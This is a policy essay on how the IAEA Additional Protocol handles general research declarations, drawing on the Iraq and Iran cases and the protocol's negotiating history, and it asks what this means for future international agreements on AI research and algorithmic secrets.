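# Declaring research activity without disclosing the know-how itself in nuclear and AI agreements

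## Why agreements ask about research, and what states want to keep secret

A research declaration is a formal statement in which a party to an agreement says what research it is doing, where, and why. States already make such declarations under nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirms that they keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement whose model text dates from 1997, states describe certain nuclear research to the IAEA in general terms without disclosing the know-how, meaning the knowledge that would let someone else reproduce the result.

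As of early December 2026, no treaty in force requires a state to declare its AI research, and the debate is still about what an agreement should contain. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) sketched a safety pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In November, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposed limits on the most advanced AI development that outsiders could verify and audit. Whether AI research declarations could be as general as the nuclear ones and still be useful depends on how much a short description reveals and to whom.

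### What material accounting missed in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The IAEA's governing board approved a standard text for these safeguards agreements in 1971. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, the text's negotiators saw getting plutonium or enriched uranium as the main obstacle to building a bomb, so they based the system on bookkeeping. A state reports what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check that none of it is missing.

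On routine visits, IAEA inspectors could go only to agreed points inside facilities the state had declared. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but governments came to see that as a confrontation, and the director general needed a compelling case for the board.

The system worked well for declared material, and Rosenthal and colleagues know of no significant diversion of it under these agreements. The problem was undeclared activity. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq, and they found an extensive clandestine weapons programme. Some of it was at Al Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA had been inspecting three declared facilities. Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and operated equipment for enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope needed for bombs) in other buildings on the site that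 no inspector had visited.

Iraq had broken its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but much of its programme had never been reportable. A state did not have to notify the IAEA of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went into it, so Iraq could bring large plants to an advanced stage of construction without reporting them. It also did not have to report workshops and laboratories that handled no nuclear material.

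Those workshops are why safeguards now extend to research. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in a very fast rotor, so that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Long before any uranium goes in, engineers have to make rotors, balance them and run them on test stands. Safeguards that only track nuclear material therefore begin after much of the development is over. Iraq owned equipment for this early work. Rosenthal and colleagues judge such activities so specialised that, had the IAEA known of them, they would have pointed to a hidden programme.

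The IAEA and its member states spent the next six years on a remedy, and the board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997. The protocol supplements the older safeguards agreement by requiring states to declare far more about their nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of plants from the uranium mine to the waste store), including research that involves no nuclear material. The IAEA may question the declaration and, where necessary, visit. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), the stated aim is to provide assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

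The IAEA can check these declarations without learning how a state's centrifuges work. Its *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain that inspectors compare what a state declares with other evidence, such as its purchases abroad or traces of material in environmental samples. A declaration therefore has to be specific enough for inspectors to notice a purchase it doesn't explain, which takes much less detail than a complete technical account. The guidelines also mention balancing the benefit of more information against the burden of supplying it. After hard bargaining over that balance, the negotiators left every item that also has ordinary industrial uses off their lists of reportable equipment.

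### From purpose to recipe

Descriptions of research can be sorted into four levels of detail. The table illustrates each level with the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945 and a well-known finding about language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text.

| Level of detail | Plutonium bomb | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A weapon that draws its energy from nuclear fission | A better model from the same amount of computing |
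| Approach | Start the chain reaction by compressing the plutonium, instead of shooting two pieces together | Study how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text |
| Central idea | Surround the core with explosives shaped to send a blast wave evenly inwards | Enlarge the model and the training text in equal proportion |
| Full recipe | Drawings, materials and timing, with the skill of people who have done it | Code, settings and data, with the skill of people who have done it |

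Governments have set limits on this scale before. In 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official history of its bomb project. The report explained the military significance of fission and the principle of the simpler gun-type bomb, in which one piece of uranium is shot into another. It also described in general terms how the materials were produced, but it did not mention implosion, the compression method in the table.

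In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names the dangers at the lower end of the table. A data hazard is the risk from spreading specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is the risk from spreading a general idea "even without a data-rich detailed specification". Bostrom argues that the idea may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and that merely showing that something is possible sometimes helps a great deal. On that view, even a line about purpose can be informative if it reveals that a serious laboratory thinks a goal is within reach. He adds that trying to hide an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. A conspicuous blank in a declaration could lead an adversary to the same conclusion.

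Everything then depends on what "suitably prepared" means, and the history of the bomb suggests that the preparation needed can be extensive. MacKenzie (1996) addresses this question in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an everyday example of tacit knowledge.

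The central idea of the atomic bomb was essentially in place by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it in five lectures to new recruits at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. By then the staff had found that no military gun was fast or light enough to adapt, that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the first laboratory samples, and that casting explosives without cracks or bubbles required its own research.

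Copying a weapon was also slow. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, cite the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who in June 1945 gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb design. Soviet designers trying to reproduce it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original.

This is good evidence that a description alone is not enough to build a bomb, but it does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to produce its plutonium in a country wrecked by war, and no one can say how many of the four years that took. The paper also acknowledges that relevant skills can come from civilian nuclear power, and that its research does not rule out a crude device that people willing to take short cuts could assemble fairly quickly.

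The language-model example looks different. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that told them to increase training text more slowly than model size. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then showed that the two should grow in step, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they built. The finding fits in one sentence, and a laboratory that already trains large models can apply it in its next training run, using tacit skill acquired in its ordinary work. The example shows only that such short secrets exist, and that in AI an experienced laboratory can need little beyond the central idea to work out the full recipe. How typical such secrets are is a separate empirical question.

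### Algorithmic research and the limits of counting chips

Chinchilla scaling is a product of algorithmic research, which is work on the methods for training and running AI systems rather than on the chips and data they use. This research includes the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it during training. Compute is the computing work that goes into training, testing or running a system. It is AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material because it requires physical chips that an inspector could count, and a good deal of thinking about AI agreements starts from it.

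But the count doesn't capture better methods, which get more out of the same chips. Researchers express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through a case in which methods improve threefold each year. In that case, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

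Gains from better methods multiply with those from better hardware and higher spending. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the product effective compute and estimates that it grows roughly tenfold each year, with hardware alone contributing a factor of about 1.5. Inspectors who counted every chip in a country would still know only part of that product. A fixed limit on compute would also lose its meaning as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous training could move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip ever became enough for such training, it adds, control through compute would probably be infeasible.

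How fast this happens is uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that such figures rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, some of which could shift an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also calls "algorithmic progress" a loose name, since part of the gain comes from better training data.

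Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which discoveries made AI training more efficient. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They swapped out a small model's modern components and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each, and all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten combined.

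The large gains came from two other changes, Chinchilla scaling and the switch from the LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one step at a time) to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The experiments used models with under 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards, and the results for larger models are extrapolated.

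If the extrapolation holds, it poses a problem for anyone drafting a declaration, because most of the reconstructed progress of a decade comes from two ideas that can each be stated in a sentence. These ideas are also more valuable with more compute, so a leak would help a rival with vast data centres more than it would help a small group with a few chips.

### Who must not read it

In the nuclear case, states keep details secret mainly to stop weapons knowledge from spreading. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an enemy hazard, in which information strengthens an actual or potential enemy and so increases the threat. Nearly every party to the agreement fears that the knowledge will reach someone who wants a bomb and lacks one, so a state that withholds centrifuge drawings from its declaration is acting in line with the treaty's purpose. The IAEA has good reason to accept this. Its guidelines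 provide for strict protection of confidential information and for managed access, in which visits are arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing what the state needs to protect.

AI developers mostly keep information secret to protect a lead over their rivals. Bostrom uses the term "competitiveness hazard" for the risk that a rival gains from information and one's own position weakens. He treats the theft of intellectual property as a special case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that this makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the systems. Between states, the lead may also be military, so the enemy hazard applies again in a narrower form, where the concern is one particular enemy.

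In an AI agreement, the enemy a state wants to keep its research from is likely to be the other signatory. A promise to keep declarations confidential from third parties protects a centrifuge design well enough, but it does little for an American AI laboratory if Chinese officials are entitled to read its declaration, or for a Chinese laboratory if American officials are.

Secrecy can serve both to protect a competitive lead and to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, in either field. Firms that enrich uranium have commercial designs to protect, and an AI method that cuts the need for compute puts dangerous capabilities within reach of more people, whoever is in the lead. But the design of a fission bomb is as dangerous in the wrong hands today as it was in 1945, whereas a lead in methods lasts only until competitors find the same thing or something better. Bostrom describes a leader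 in military technology who expects every discovery to leak eventually and relies on a steady stream of new ones to stay ahead. For a state in that position, when a declaration is due could matter as much as how detailed it is.

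## What the Additional Protocol asks states to say about research

The Additional Protocol contains two duties to declare research, a firm one for work connected with the government and a weaker one for private work. Under Article 2.a.(i), a state must give the IAEA "a general description of and information specifying the location of" research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls the work, or if someone carries it out on the state's behalf. This applies wherever the work happens, so a government that pays for such a study in a foreign laboratory must declare it.

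Article 2.b.(i) covers research that has no such link to the state. The government promises only to "make every reasonable effort" to supply the same general description and location. The article applies only to work inside the country on enrichment, reprocessing (the chemical treatment of spent fuel to recover plutonium and uranium) or the processing of intermediate or high-level radioactive waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. All three can yield material for a bomb. Neither article covers a company that, without government funding, control or specific authorisation, designs a reactor or a new way of making fuel.

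Deciding which article applies can be difficult. In its 2004 guidelines, the IAEA lists ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of state involvement, and it advises governments to ask when they are unsure. The choice matters because a state that overlooks a government project has failed in its duty, whereas it may overlook a private one and still have done everything it promised.

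### Which research counts

Research counts if it specifically relates to developing a process or system for converting or enriching nuclear material, fabricating fuel, reprocessing, or the kinds of waste processing just mentioned, or for reactors or critical facilities (test assemblies that sustain a chain reaction at very low power). Basic science is excluded, as is research on industrial isotopes, medicine, hydrology, farming, health and environmental effects, or better maintenance.

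The exemption for basic science needs a test, because applied work can look basic while it is going on. The IAEA suggests asking whether the research, if it succeeds, will have a direct application, and whether that application belongs, at least in part, to the development of one of the listed processes. If both answers are yes, the state must declare the work. For example, it must declare a chemist's measurements of reaction rates for a new reprocessing method, but not similar work to recover a medical isotope from an irradiated target. The intended use determines whether the work is declared, even if both projects use the same lab bench and instruments.

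The purpose of some research is fairly obvious from the hardware involved. Enrichment plants work with uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, and the IAEA cites research on components made from materials that resist it as an example of reportable work. Feasibility studies and computer simulations also count if they address one of the listed processes, so a project can become reportable before anyone builds anything.

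Safety research is harder to classify, because the protocol exempts work on maintenance and on health and environmental effects but not work on safety, which overlaps with all of them. The IAEA reasons that safety is part of designing the process itself, so a state should declare research on removing heat from a reactor that has lost its coolant. The state may leave out work on a device that checks whether a power reactor's cooling pipes are still sound, because that counts as maintenance. The IAEA concedes that governments will have to use judgement in some cases.

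### Filling in the form

The first guidelines, which the IAEA issued in August 1997, did little more than repeat the protocol's words on research. Both governments and the agency found this insufficient. The IAEA began a revision in mid-2002, discussed a draft with governments in London in October 2003 and published the result in May 2004. Unlike the protocol, the guidelines are not binding, but nearly every state that had submitted a declaration before 2004 had followed them.

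A declaration is a table. Its header lists the state, the safeguards agreement, the article, a serial number, the date and the period covered. Each project has its own row, which any later document can identify by state, declaration number and row number.

The state enters one of the areas that make research reportable, such as enrichment, in the fuel-cycle stage column. If the project also relates to other stages, the state lists them under comments.

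The next column is for the location, which the IAEA wants stated precisely. The state has to name the organisation that does the work, even if it also names a parent body, and give its address. Inspectors must be able to tell from the address where the laboratory lies in relation to other declared places, and to identify it unambiguously when they announce a visit. If the address isn't clear enough for that, the state adds geographic coordinates. Each place where the work is done needs its own row. If the work is on a declared nuclear site, the state also has to cross-reference the entry for the building that houses it. The word "general" in the protocol applies only to the description of the research, not to its location.

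Then comes the description. The IAEA asks for it at the level of the programme or project and adds that "details are not required or needed", provided that the text makes clear what the work is, when it is happening and what it is for. The guidelines list seven items:

1. the title of the activity;
2. its project number or another unique designation;
3. the state's connection with it;
4. a brief description of the work, including who does what if several organisations share it;
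5. the objectives, and how far the project has met them;
6. the intended application, if the objectives do not make it obvious;
7. any partner organisation in another state, with its location.

A declaration of private research omits the state's connection to the project but includes the sponsor's name and address if the sponsor is not the organisation doing the work. For both private and state-connected research, the IAEA finds it helpful if the state marks the places where it would want managed access. A government can therefore flag a sensitive laboratory in the same field of the declaration where it describes the project.

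Most of these items are administrative. Technical content can enter through the brief description, the objectives, the application and sometimes the title. The list has no fields for data or drawings. It also omits the budget, number of staff and equipment, so a project run by two people with a desktop computer and a programme employing hundreds could have entries of the same length.

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force for a state. After that, the state sends an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. A project that begins in January can go unreported for more than sixteen months, a delay that would protect secrets that lose their value quickly. Article 2.a.(x) shortens this delay for some projects by requiring the state to declare its general plans for the next ten years of fuel-cycle development, including planned research,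 once the responsible authorities have approved them. When a project stops, the state reports it one last time. If an update does not mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry still holds.

### A laser project in Ruritania

Neither the protocol nor the guidelines define "general" any further. Instead, the IAEA showed states how much to write by filling in a set of forms for an invented country, Ruritania. The first row describes an attempt to enrich uranium with lasers. Laser isotope separation works because different isotopes absorb light at slightly different frequencies, so a well-tuned laser excites one without exciting the other. The molecular version uses a gaseous compound of the element, while the atomic version uses a vapour of the element itself.

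The table below lists the parts of the row in order and places each on the four levels of detail: purpose, approach, central idea and full recipe.

| What the entry contains | Level of detail |
|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle stage: enrichment of nuclear material | Purpose |
| Address of the Advanced Projects Agency, with the site and building | None (location) |
| Title, "Isotope Separation - Phase I", and a project number | Purpose |
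| Private money, but a government laboratory | None (link to the state) |
| A feasibility study for uranium enrichment | Purpose |
| "A molecular method of laser isotope separation" | Approach |
| The method already exists for stable isotopes, and the University of Ruritania developed it | Approach, with a pointer towards the central idea |
| The study will look at two commercially available laser systems | Approach |
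| Work has just begun and should end in late 2003 | None (progress) |

The IAEA's own model of a general description names the approach as well as the purpose. It needs to, because the column for the fuel-cycle stage already gives the purpose, and a description that gave only "uranium enrichment" would add nothing. An inspector also couldn't tell from it whether the laboratory should be buying lasers or centrifuge parts.

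The reference to the university is harder to classify. Adapting a method for stable isotopes to uranium is arguably the project's central idea, since nothing else in it seems to be new. But the entry omits how the adaptation would work, including which uranium compound the laboratory would use, which frequencies would excite it, and how anyone would collect the excited molecules, so "approach" seems the better label. Still, how much a short description discloses depends partly on what else has been published. A specialist who reads this entry knows which university's papers to look up, and those papers may supply much of what it omits.

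Progress reports have a similar effect. At the start of a feasibility study, the line on progress is harmless. Two years later, the same line might record that the laboratory has met its objective. Any reader would then know that the method looks workable, even though the line contains no technical terms. This is the kind of hint Bostrom warned about.

Other Ruritanian forms reveal more about the project. A second row covers Phase II, an engineering and economic study that will estimate the cost of enrichment and produce a design for laboratory-scale test equipment. The ten-year plan schedules laboratory tests for 2003 to 2006, depending on the results of the two studies. The first annual update extends Phase II to December 2003 so that the agency can assess every commercially available laser system that might be suitable. Someone with the whole file would know the approach, the timetable,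 the point at which the project might stop, and that the search for a laser had widened. No single row contains all of this, so a state that checks its declaration row by row for secrets could still reveal more than it meant to.

The examples also vary in how much they reveal. One row concerns an oven for sintering fuel pellets (heating pressed powder until it becomes solid). The oven has to meet "a variety of specified temperature control requirements", but the entry gives none of them. A private firm, Central Laser Research, is developing lasers for the atomic method and looking for their "optimum excitation frequencies". This reveals which numbers the firm is seeking, though the numbers themselves would be part of the know-how.

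The update on a computer program for reactor fuel discloses the most, because it reports a finding. The project has concluded that certain nuclear data are not known well enough for some isotopes of the minor actinides, a group of heavy elements that build up in used fuel. The sponsors have approved a separate study to look for better data. The finding is negative and probably not sensitive, but it is still a research result, and the guidelines present it as an ordinary part of a general description.

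None of these entries comes close to giving enough detail to reproduce the work. In the laser case, Ruritania also gives away little by naming the approach, because the principle of laser enrichment was public long before 2004 and the difficult, valuable part is making it work. In a field where the most valuable secrets are the approach or the central idea, a description with the same level of detail would give away a larger share of them.

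### Six drafts in eighteen months

The first text did not include the word "general". The second volume of the negotiating history by Rosenthal and colleagues follows the protocol through six complete drafts. The IAEA's permanent staff wrote the first three, and the chairman of a negotiating committee wrote the others. The IAEA's governing board set up this committee on 14 June 1996, and according to the IAEA, representatives of 61 states attended its first meetings that July.

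| Text | What the state must supply | Whose research |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 1995 | "a description of the nature and location" | All of it, to the extent known to the state |
| Third draft, May 1996 | "A description, the status and location" | State-linked research in most fields; all research on enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment |
| Fourth draft, October 1996 | "A general description and location" | State-linked research, with private work in a separate and weaker article |
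| Approved text, May 1997 | "A general description of and information specifying the location" | As in the fourth draft |

Germany raised the problem that dominated the talks on these articles. At the board's meeting in December 1995, it explained that many separate bodies in industry and science planned, paid for and carried out nuclear activities. These bodies had to obey general laws, but most of their activities needed no registration or licence, and many were under no government guidance. Germany wanted to know which information a state had to supply in every case and which it had to supply only if it already had it.

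In response, the secretariat's third draft divided the research into two groups. For conversion, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical assemblies and accelerators (later removed from the list), a state would report only research it owned, funded or authorised. For enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment, it would report all research, including private work. Governments would therefore still have to answer for companies they did not control. Japan said that states could not usually obtain such information from private firms and could not guarantee that it was correct. Canada also expected difficulty. Egypt and Slovakia proposed entirely dropping the requirement to report research that did not involve nuclear material.

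Some governments wanted domestic law to limit the whole duty to supply information. In July 1996 Germany proposed making the duty subject to the laws in force in each state, and Belgium suggested similar wording. The secretariat replied that this would let a state neutralise the protocol by passing laws against it. When the committee met again in October, the secretariat opened the debate by reminding members that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking international law. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that the committee accepted this. States cannot use present or future legislation to withhold information, and they must pass any laws they need to comply.

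The committee gave way on private research. Germany argued that automatic reporting should apply only to work with government involvement, and that states should make every reasonable effort to report certain private activities when the IAEA specifically asked. The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to the weaker article. The chairman moved it anyway in his draft of 18 October, but without the condition that the IAEA ask first. The word "general" also first appears in the research articles in that draft.

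By January 1997 nobody objected to separating the research that states had a firm duty to declare from the research they had to make "every reasonable effort" to declare. Mexico complained that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes, but the United Kingdom and the chairman maintained that the phrase imposed a serious obligation, and it stayed. The chairman also agreed with the United Kingdom that the firm duty covered all research linked to the state in any way.

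In October 1996, negotiators also dropped the third draft's requirement that states report the "status" of the research. The IAEA's 2004 guidelines nonetheless ask states to report how far each project has met its objectives, which amounts to much the same thing. Because the guidelines are advisory, a state that wanted to protect a breakthrough would have some legal ground for leaving that item vague, since a progress report can reveal a lot.

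### Why the description is only general

The "general" standard limits how much information useful for proliferation can leak, since a row like Ruritania's would not help anyone build an enrichment plant. But there is not much evidence that the negotiators chose it for that reason.

The negotiating record on the research articles is mostly about private firms and the limits of government power. Delegates argued over whose research a state could be expected to know about and what would happen if its constitution or laws stood in the way. In their account of those articles, Rosenthal and colleagues report only that the chairman's next draft made editorial changes to the wording of Article 2.a.(i). They don't explain why "general" was added, and they record no debate about it.

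The secretariat did explain how much detail it wanted, in an outline attached to its third draft of May 1996. It wrote that the information it was requesting was "far from including all details of a State's nuclear activities", and described the request as a reasonable balance between the benefits of more information and the practicalities and costs of regularly providing and using it. The IAEA repeated this explanation almost unchanged in its guidelines eight years later. The outline came out five months before "general" was added to the text, so the secretariat was already asking for less than full detail when the draft still read only "a description". Adding the word may simply have written that intention into the treaty.

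In the same outline, the secretariat acknowledged that a state might regard some of the information as commercially or technically sensitive. It said the IAEA would protect whatever it received, under the confidentiality duty in the existing safeguards agreements, and would keep its procedures under review. It did not suggest that states protect sensitive information by writing less. The preamble of the approved protocol similarly restates the IAEA's duty to take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets that come to its knowledge.

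A neighbouring article supports the same conclusion. Article 2.b.(ii) allows the IAEA to ask about activities close to a nuclear site if it suspects a connection with the site. The third draft required "a description" of those activities, and the approved text requires "a general description". The IAEA's guidelines give the storage of heavy equipment and the manufacture of machine tools as examples. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons does not require vague descriptions of heavy equipment storage. Rosenthal and colleagues treat the chairman's changes to this article as editorial too, though they were following the dispute over constitutional limits at that point and may have had no reason to discuss one adjective.

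The IAEA's right to ask follow-up questions is also hard to reconcile with the idea that negotiators kept the first description short for secrecy. Under Article 2.c, the agency can ask a state to amplify or clarify anything it has declared, as far as safeguards require. The secretariat's outline called the answers an essential contribution to transparency. This arrangement makes more sense if the negotiators kept the description short because detail was burdensome to provide. Every state sends a little information about everything, and the IAEA asks for more where something puzzles it.

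This evidence has gaps. The committee's official records are summaries, and they omit the private talks in which delegates and the chairman often worked on the hardest points. Rosenthal and colleagues also left out requests for clarification, though they recognised that some were veiled objections. The US Department of Energy paid for their study, but it does not give only the American view. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a blog post, praised it for describing what the various parties actually said, unlike some supposed negotiating histories that give only one party's opinions. The post's main example came from a legal dispute in which its author had taken a side, and the post found that the study supported that side. A worry about spreading nuclear knowledge may well have influenced some delegations without appearing in the recorded discussion of these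 articles. The recorded reasons are the burden of reporting, the cost of using the reports and the limits on what a government can demand from private firms.

As a model for AI, the Additional Protocol shows that states will accept a duty to describe research in a few lines, and that an inspectorate can ask for more when it needs to. It is weaker evidence that keeping the description short is enough to protect secrets, because the negotiators left much of that protection to the IAEA's confidentiality rules and to managed access. If rivals read each other's declarations, the wording would have to do more to protect those secrets.

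## How inspectors get from a general description to a judgement

A general description can be enough because the IAEA doesn't have to judge a project from the description alone. Inspectors use it to work out which purchases, buildings and traces of material would fit the project. If everything they learn fits, the laboratory never has to disclose the technical detail. If something doesn't fit, they ask only about that.

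Ruritania's study of molecular laser enrichment, from the IAEA's model forms, shows how this works.

| Step | What comes out | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Purpose, approach and address | The IAEA |
| Comparison with other evidence | Nothing more from Ruritania | The IAEA; Ruritania may not notice |
| Clarification request | The answer to a specific question | The IAEA; Ruritania also learns what puzzled the agency |
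| Complementary access | The room, the equipment and traces of material, except what Ruritania may cover | The inspectors, and whoever analyses their samples |
| Report back | What the agency did and concluded | Ruritania; other states get general results |

### Following up one laser project

Inspectors can start with Ruritania's own documents. The laboratory stands on a declared nuclear site, so its entry should match the row for that building in the site declaration. The ten-year plan should list the laboratory tests that will follow if the study succeeds. If the plan already included a pilot plant, inspectors would have a question to ask before they looked at any outside evidence.

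Inspectors next look at trade. States declare their exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. The list may not help much with Ruritania, which is studying commercially available lasers, because the negotiators left out equipment with ordinary industrial uses. The agency would have to learn of a laser purchase some other way.

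Suppose an inspector hears that the laboratory has bought an electron gun for vaporising metal. Metal vapour is used in the atomic method of laser enrichment, but Ruritania declared the molecular method. The inspector can notice the mismatch only because Ruritania named its method.

The agency can now make a clarification request under Article 2.c. It could ask what the electron gun is for, but it probably could not ask for the laser's frequencies. Under the IAEA's guidelines, Ruritania's reply counts as a new declaration with its own number, so inspectors can compare later statements with it. If Ruritania replies that another group in the building uses the gun to coat mirrors, it has settled the matter without revealing anything about its laser method.

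Article 4.d normally gives the state a chance to explain before the agency asks for a visit. The agency can request the visit first if it thinks a delay would defeat its purpose, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer.

If the answer is unconvincing, the IAEA can use complementary access, which is a visit beyond its routine inspections of nuclear material. On a declared nuclear site, it can choose a building and check for undeclared material or activities without first finding a discrepancy. Its right to visit is weaker for a research laboratory elsewhere, because it needs a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. If the state cannot provide access to such a laboratory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

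The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. If inspectors are already on the site for other safeguards work, it can cut this to two hours, or to less in exceptional circumstances. The agency alone decides which circumstances are exceptional. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Syria and Saudi Arabia wanted 48 or even 72 hours, because entry procedures for inspectors and their equipment differed between countries. Japan accepted the shortest notice for something like a "hot pursuit". The IAEA's secretariat found that phrase too dramatic and also wanted to cover an inspector who sees something puzzling during a visit. It reported that 15 minutes' notice had consistently worked in field trials.

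### Who decides what inspectors may see

Ruritania can ask for managed access under Article 7. Its staff might cover the screen that shows the laser's frequency while inspectors wipe the benches for traces of uranium. The negotiators had little trouble agreeing on this principle, but they argued about which reasons a state could give for restricting access, because without limits a state could keep inspectors out of any room.

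The secretariat's early wording allowed managed access for safety and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. Germany wanted it to also protect information that could help others build weapons. It cited a late-1950s agreement under which the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany kept centrifuge technology classified, and called this one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever taken. By this argument, the technology could spread through an inspector who learned too much at a centrifuge plant. Germany also wanted to make managed access mandatory, but the secretariat thought it inappropriate to impose a protection on states that did not want it.

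After the first meetings in July 1996, Germany proposed in writing that states could also protect "classified" information. The Netherlands shared the centrifuge secrets that Germany was worried about, but its delegate objected that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified. The United States had used managed access in arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union and thought it worked, but did not want a text that made everything subject to it. The secretariat also insisted on a list of specific reasons. Germany then offered to reconsider its proposal if the list included security, and the chairman found a general feeling against the word "classified".

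Australia had raised national security as another possible ground. In January 1997 it reconsidered, because people could interpret the phrase in various ways, and proposed replacements that included "proliferation sensitive information". The final article covers such information, along with safety, physical protection (the guarding of nuclear sites and material), and proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

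To justify managed access, a government has to place the information under one of the agreed grounds, and classifying it as secret is not enough. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude, however, that the government decides for itself which information falls under those grounds, including what is commercially sensitive.

The agency has a corresponding power, because managed access may not prevent it from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Greece wanted the text to add that the agency decides what is necessary, but the chairman thought this superfluous because everyone already understood it that way. So Ruritania can decide that the laser's frequency is secret, but not whether inspectors need to take samples. The two sides have to agree on a way to conduct the visit that respects both decisions. Rosenthal and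 colleagues found nothing in the record on how to do this within two hours, and suggest that standing arrangements could cover it.

If a state uses managed access because a project is too sensitive for inspectors to see in full, it must still declare the project's general description and location.

Under Article 10, the agency tells Ruritania within 60 days what it has done under the protocol. If the agency raised a question, it reports the result within 30 days of establishing it. It also sends Ruritania its overall conclusions every year. Other states learn far less, because the agency's annual safeguards report gives no results for individual countries, and a rival would learn nothing about Ruritania's lasers from the figures it does give. In 2007, 82 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded for 47 of them that all nuclear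 material had remained in peaceful activities. For the other 35, it concluded this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

### Iran's second centrifuge

The IAEA discloses much more when it takes a problem to its governing board, as it did with Iran in 2003 and 2004. On 21 October 2003, Iran sent the agency a letter that it said gave "the full scope of Iranian nuclear activities". The letter covered the P-1, an early centrifuge design, but omitted Iran's work on the more advanced P-2.

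Inspectors found the gap in Iran's account by comparing it with other evidence. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), talks with former Iranian officials and inspections elsewhere suggested that Iran might have drawings of the P-2 centrifuge. The agency asked Iran about this in early January 2004. On 20 January, Iran acknowledged that it had received the drawings from foreign sources in the 1990s and had tested rotors without nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had given the work to a private company in Tehran, whose owner told inspectors that he had made seven shorter rotors from carbon composite because he thought Iran could not make the steel cylinders in the design.

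Iran first said that it had forgotten the P-2 under time pressure, and later argued that the older safeguards agreement did not require it to report such research. Hassan Rowhani, secretary of the country's Supreme National Security Council, made the same argument to reporters, according to IRNA's *Iran Says it was Not Necessary to Give Full Report to IAEA* (2004). In formal comments, which the agency circulated as *Communication of 5 March 2004 from the Permanent Mission* (2004), Iran said that the work had involved neither nuclear material nor the construction of a nuclear facility. It added that it had displayed a small rotor of a different design when the director general visited its Natanz enrichment site in February 2003.

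Iran could reasonably argue that its older safeguards agreement did not require it to declare rotor tests done without uranium. The Additional Protocol added that kind of work to declarations, and Iran did not sign its protocol until December 2003. The IAEA's complaint was that Iran had presented an incomplete letter as complete.

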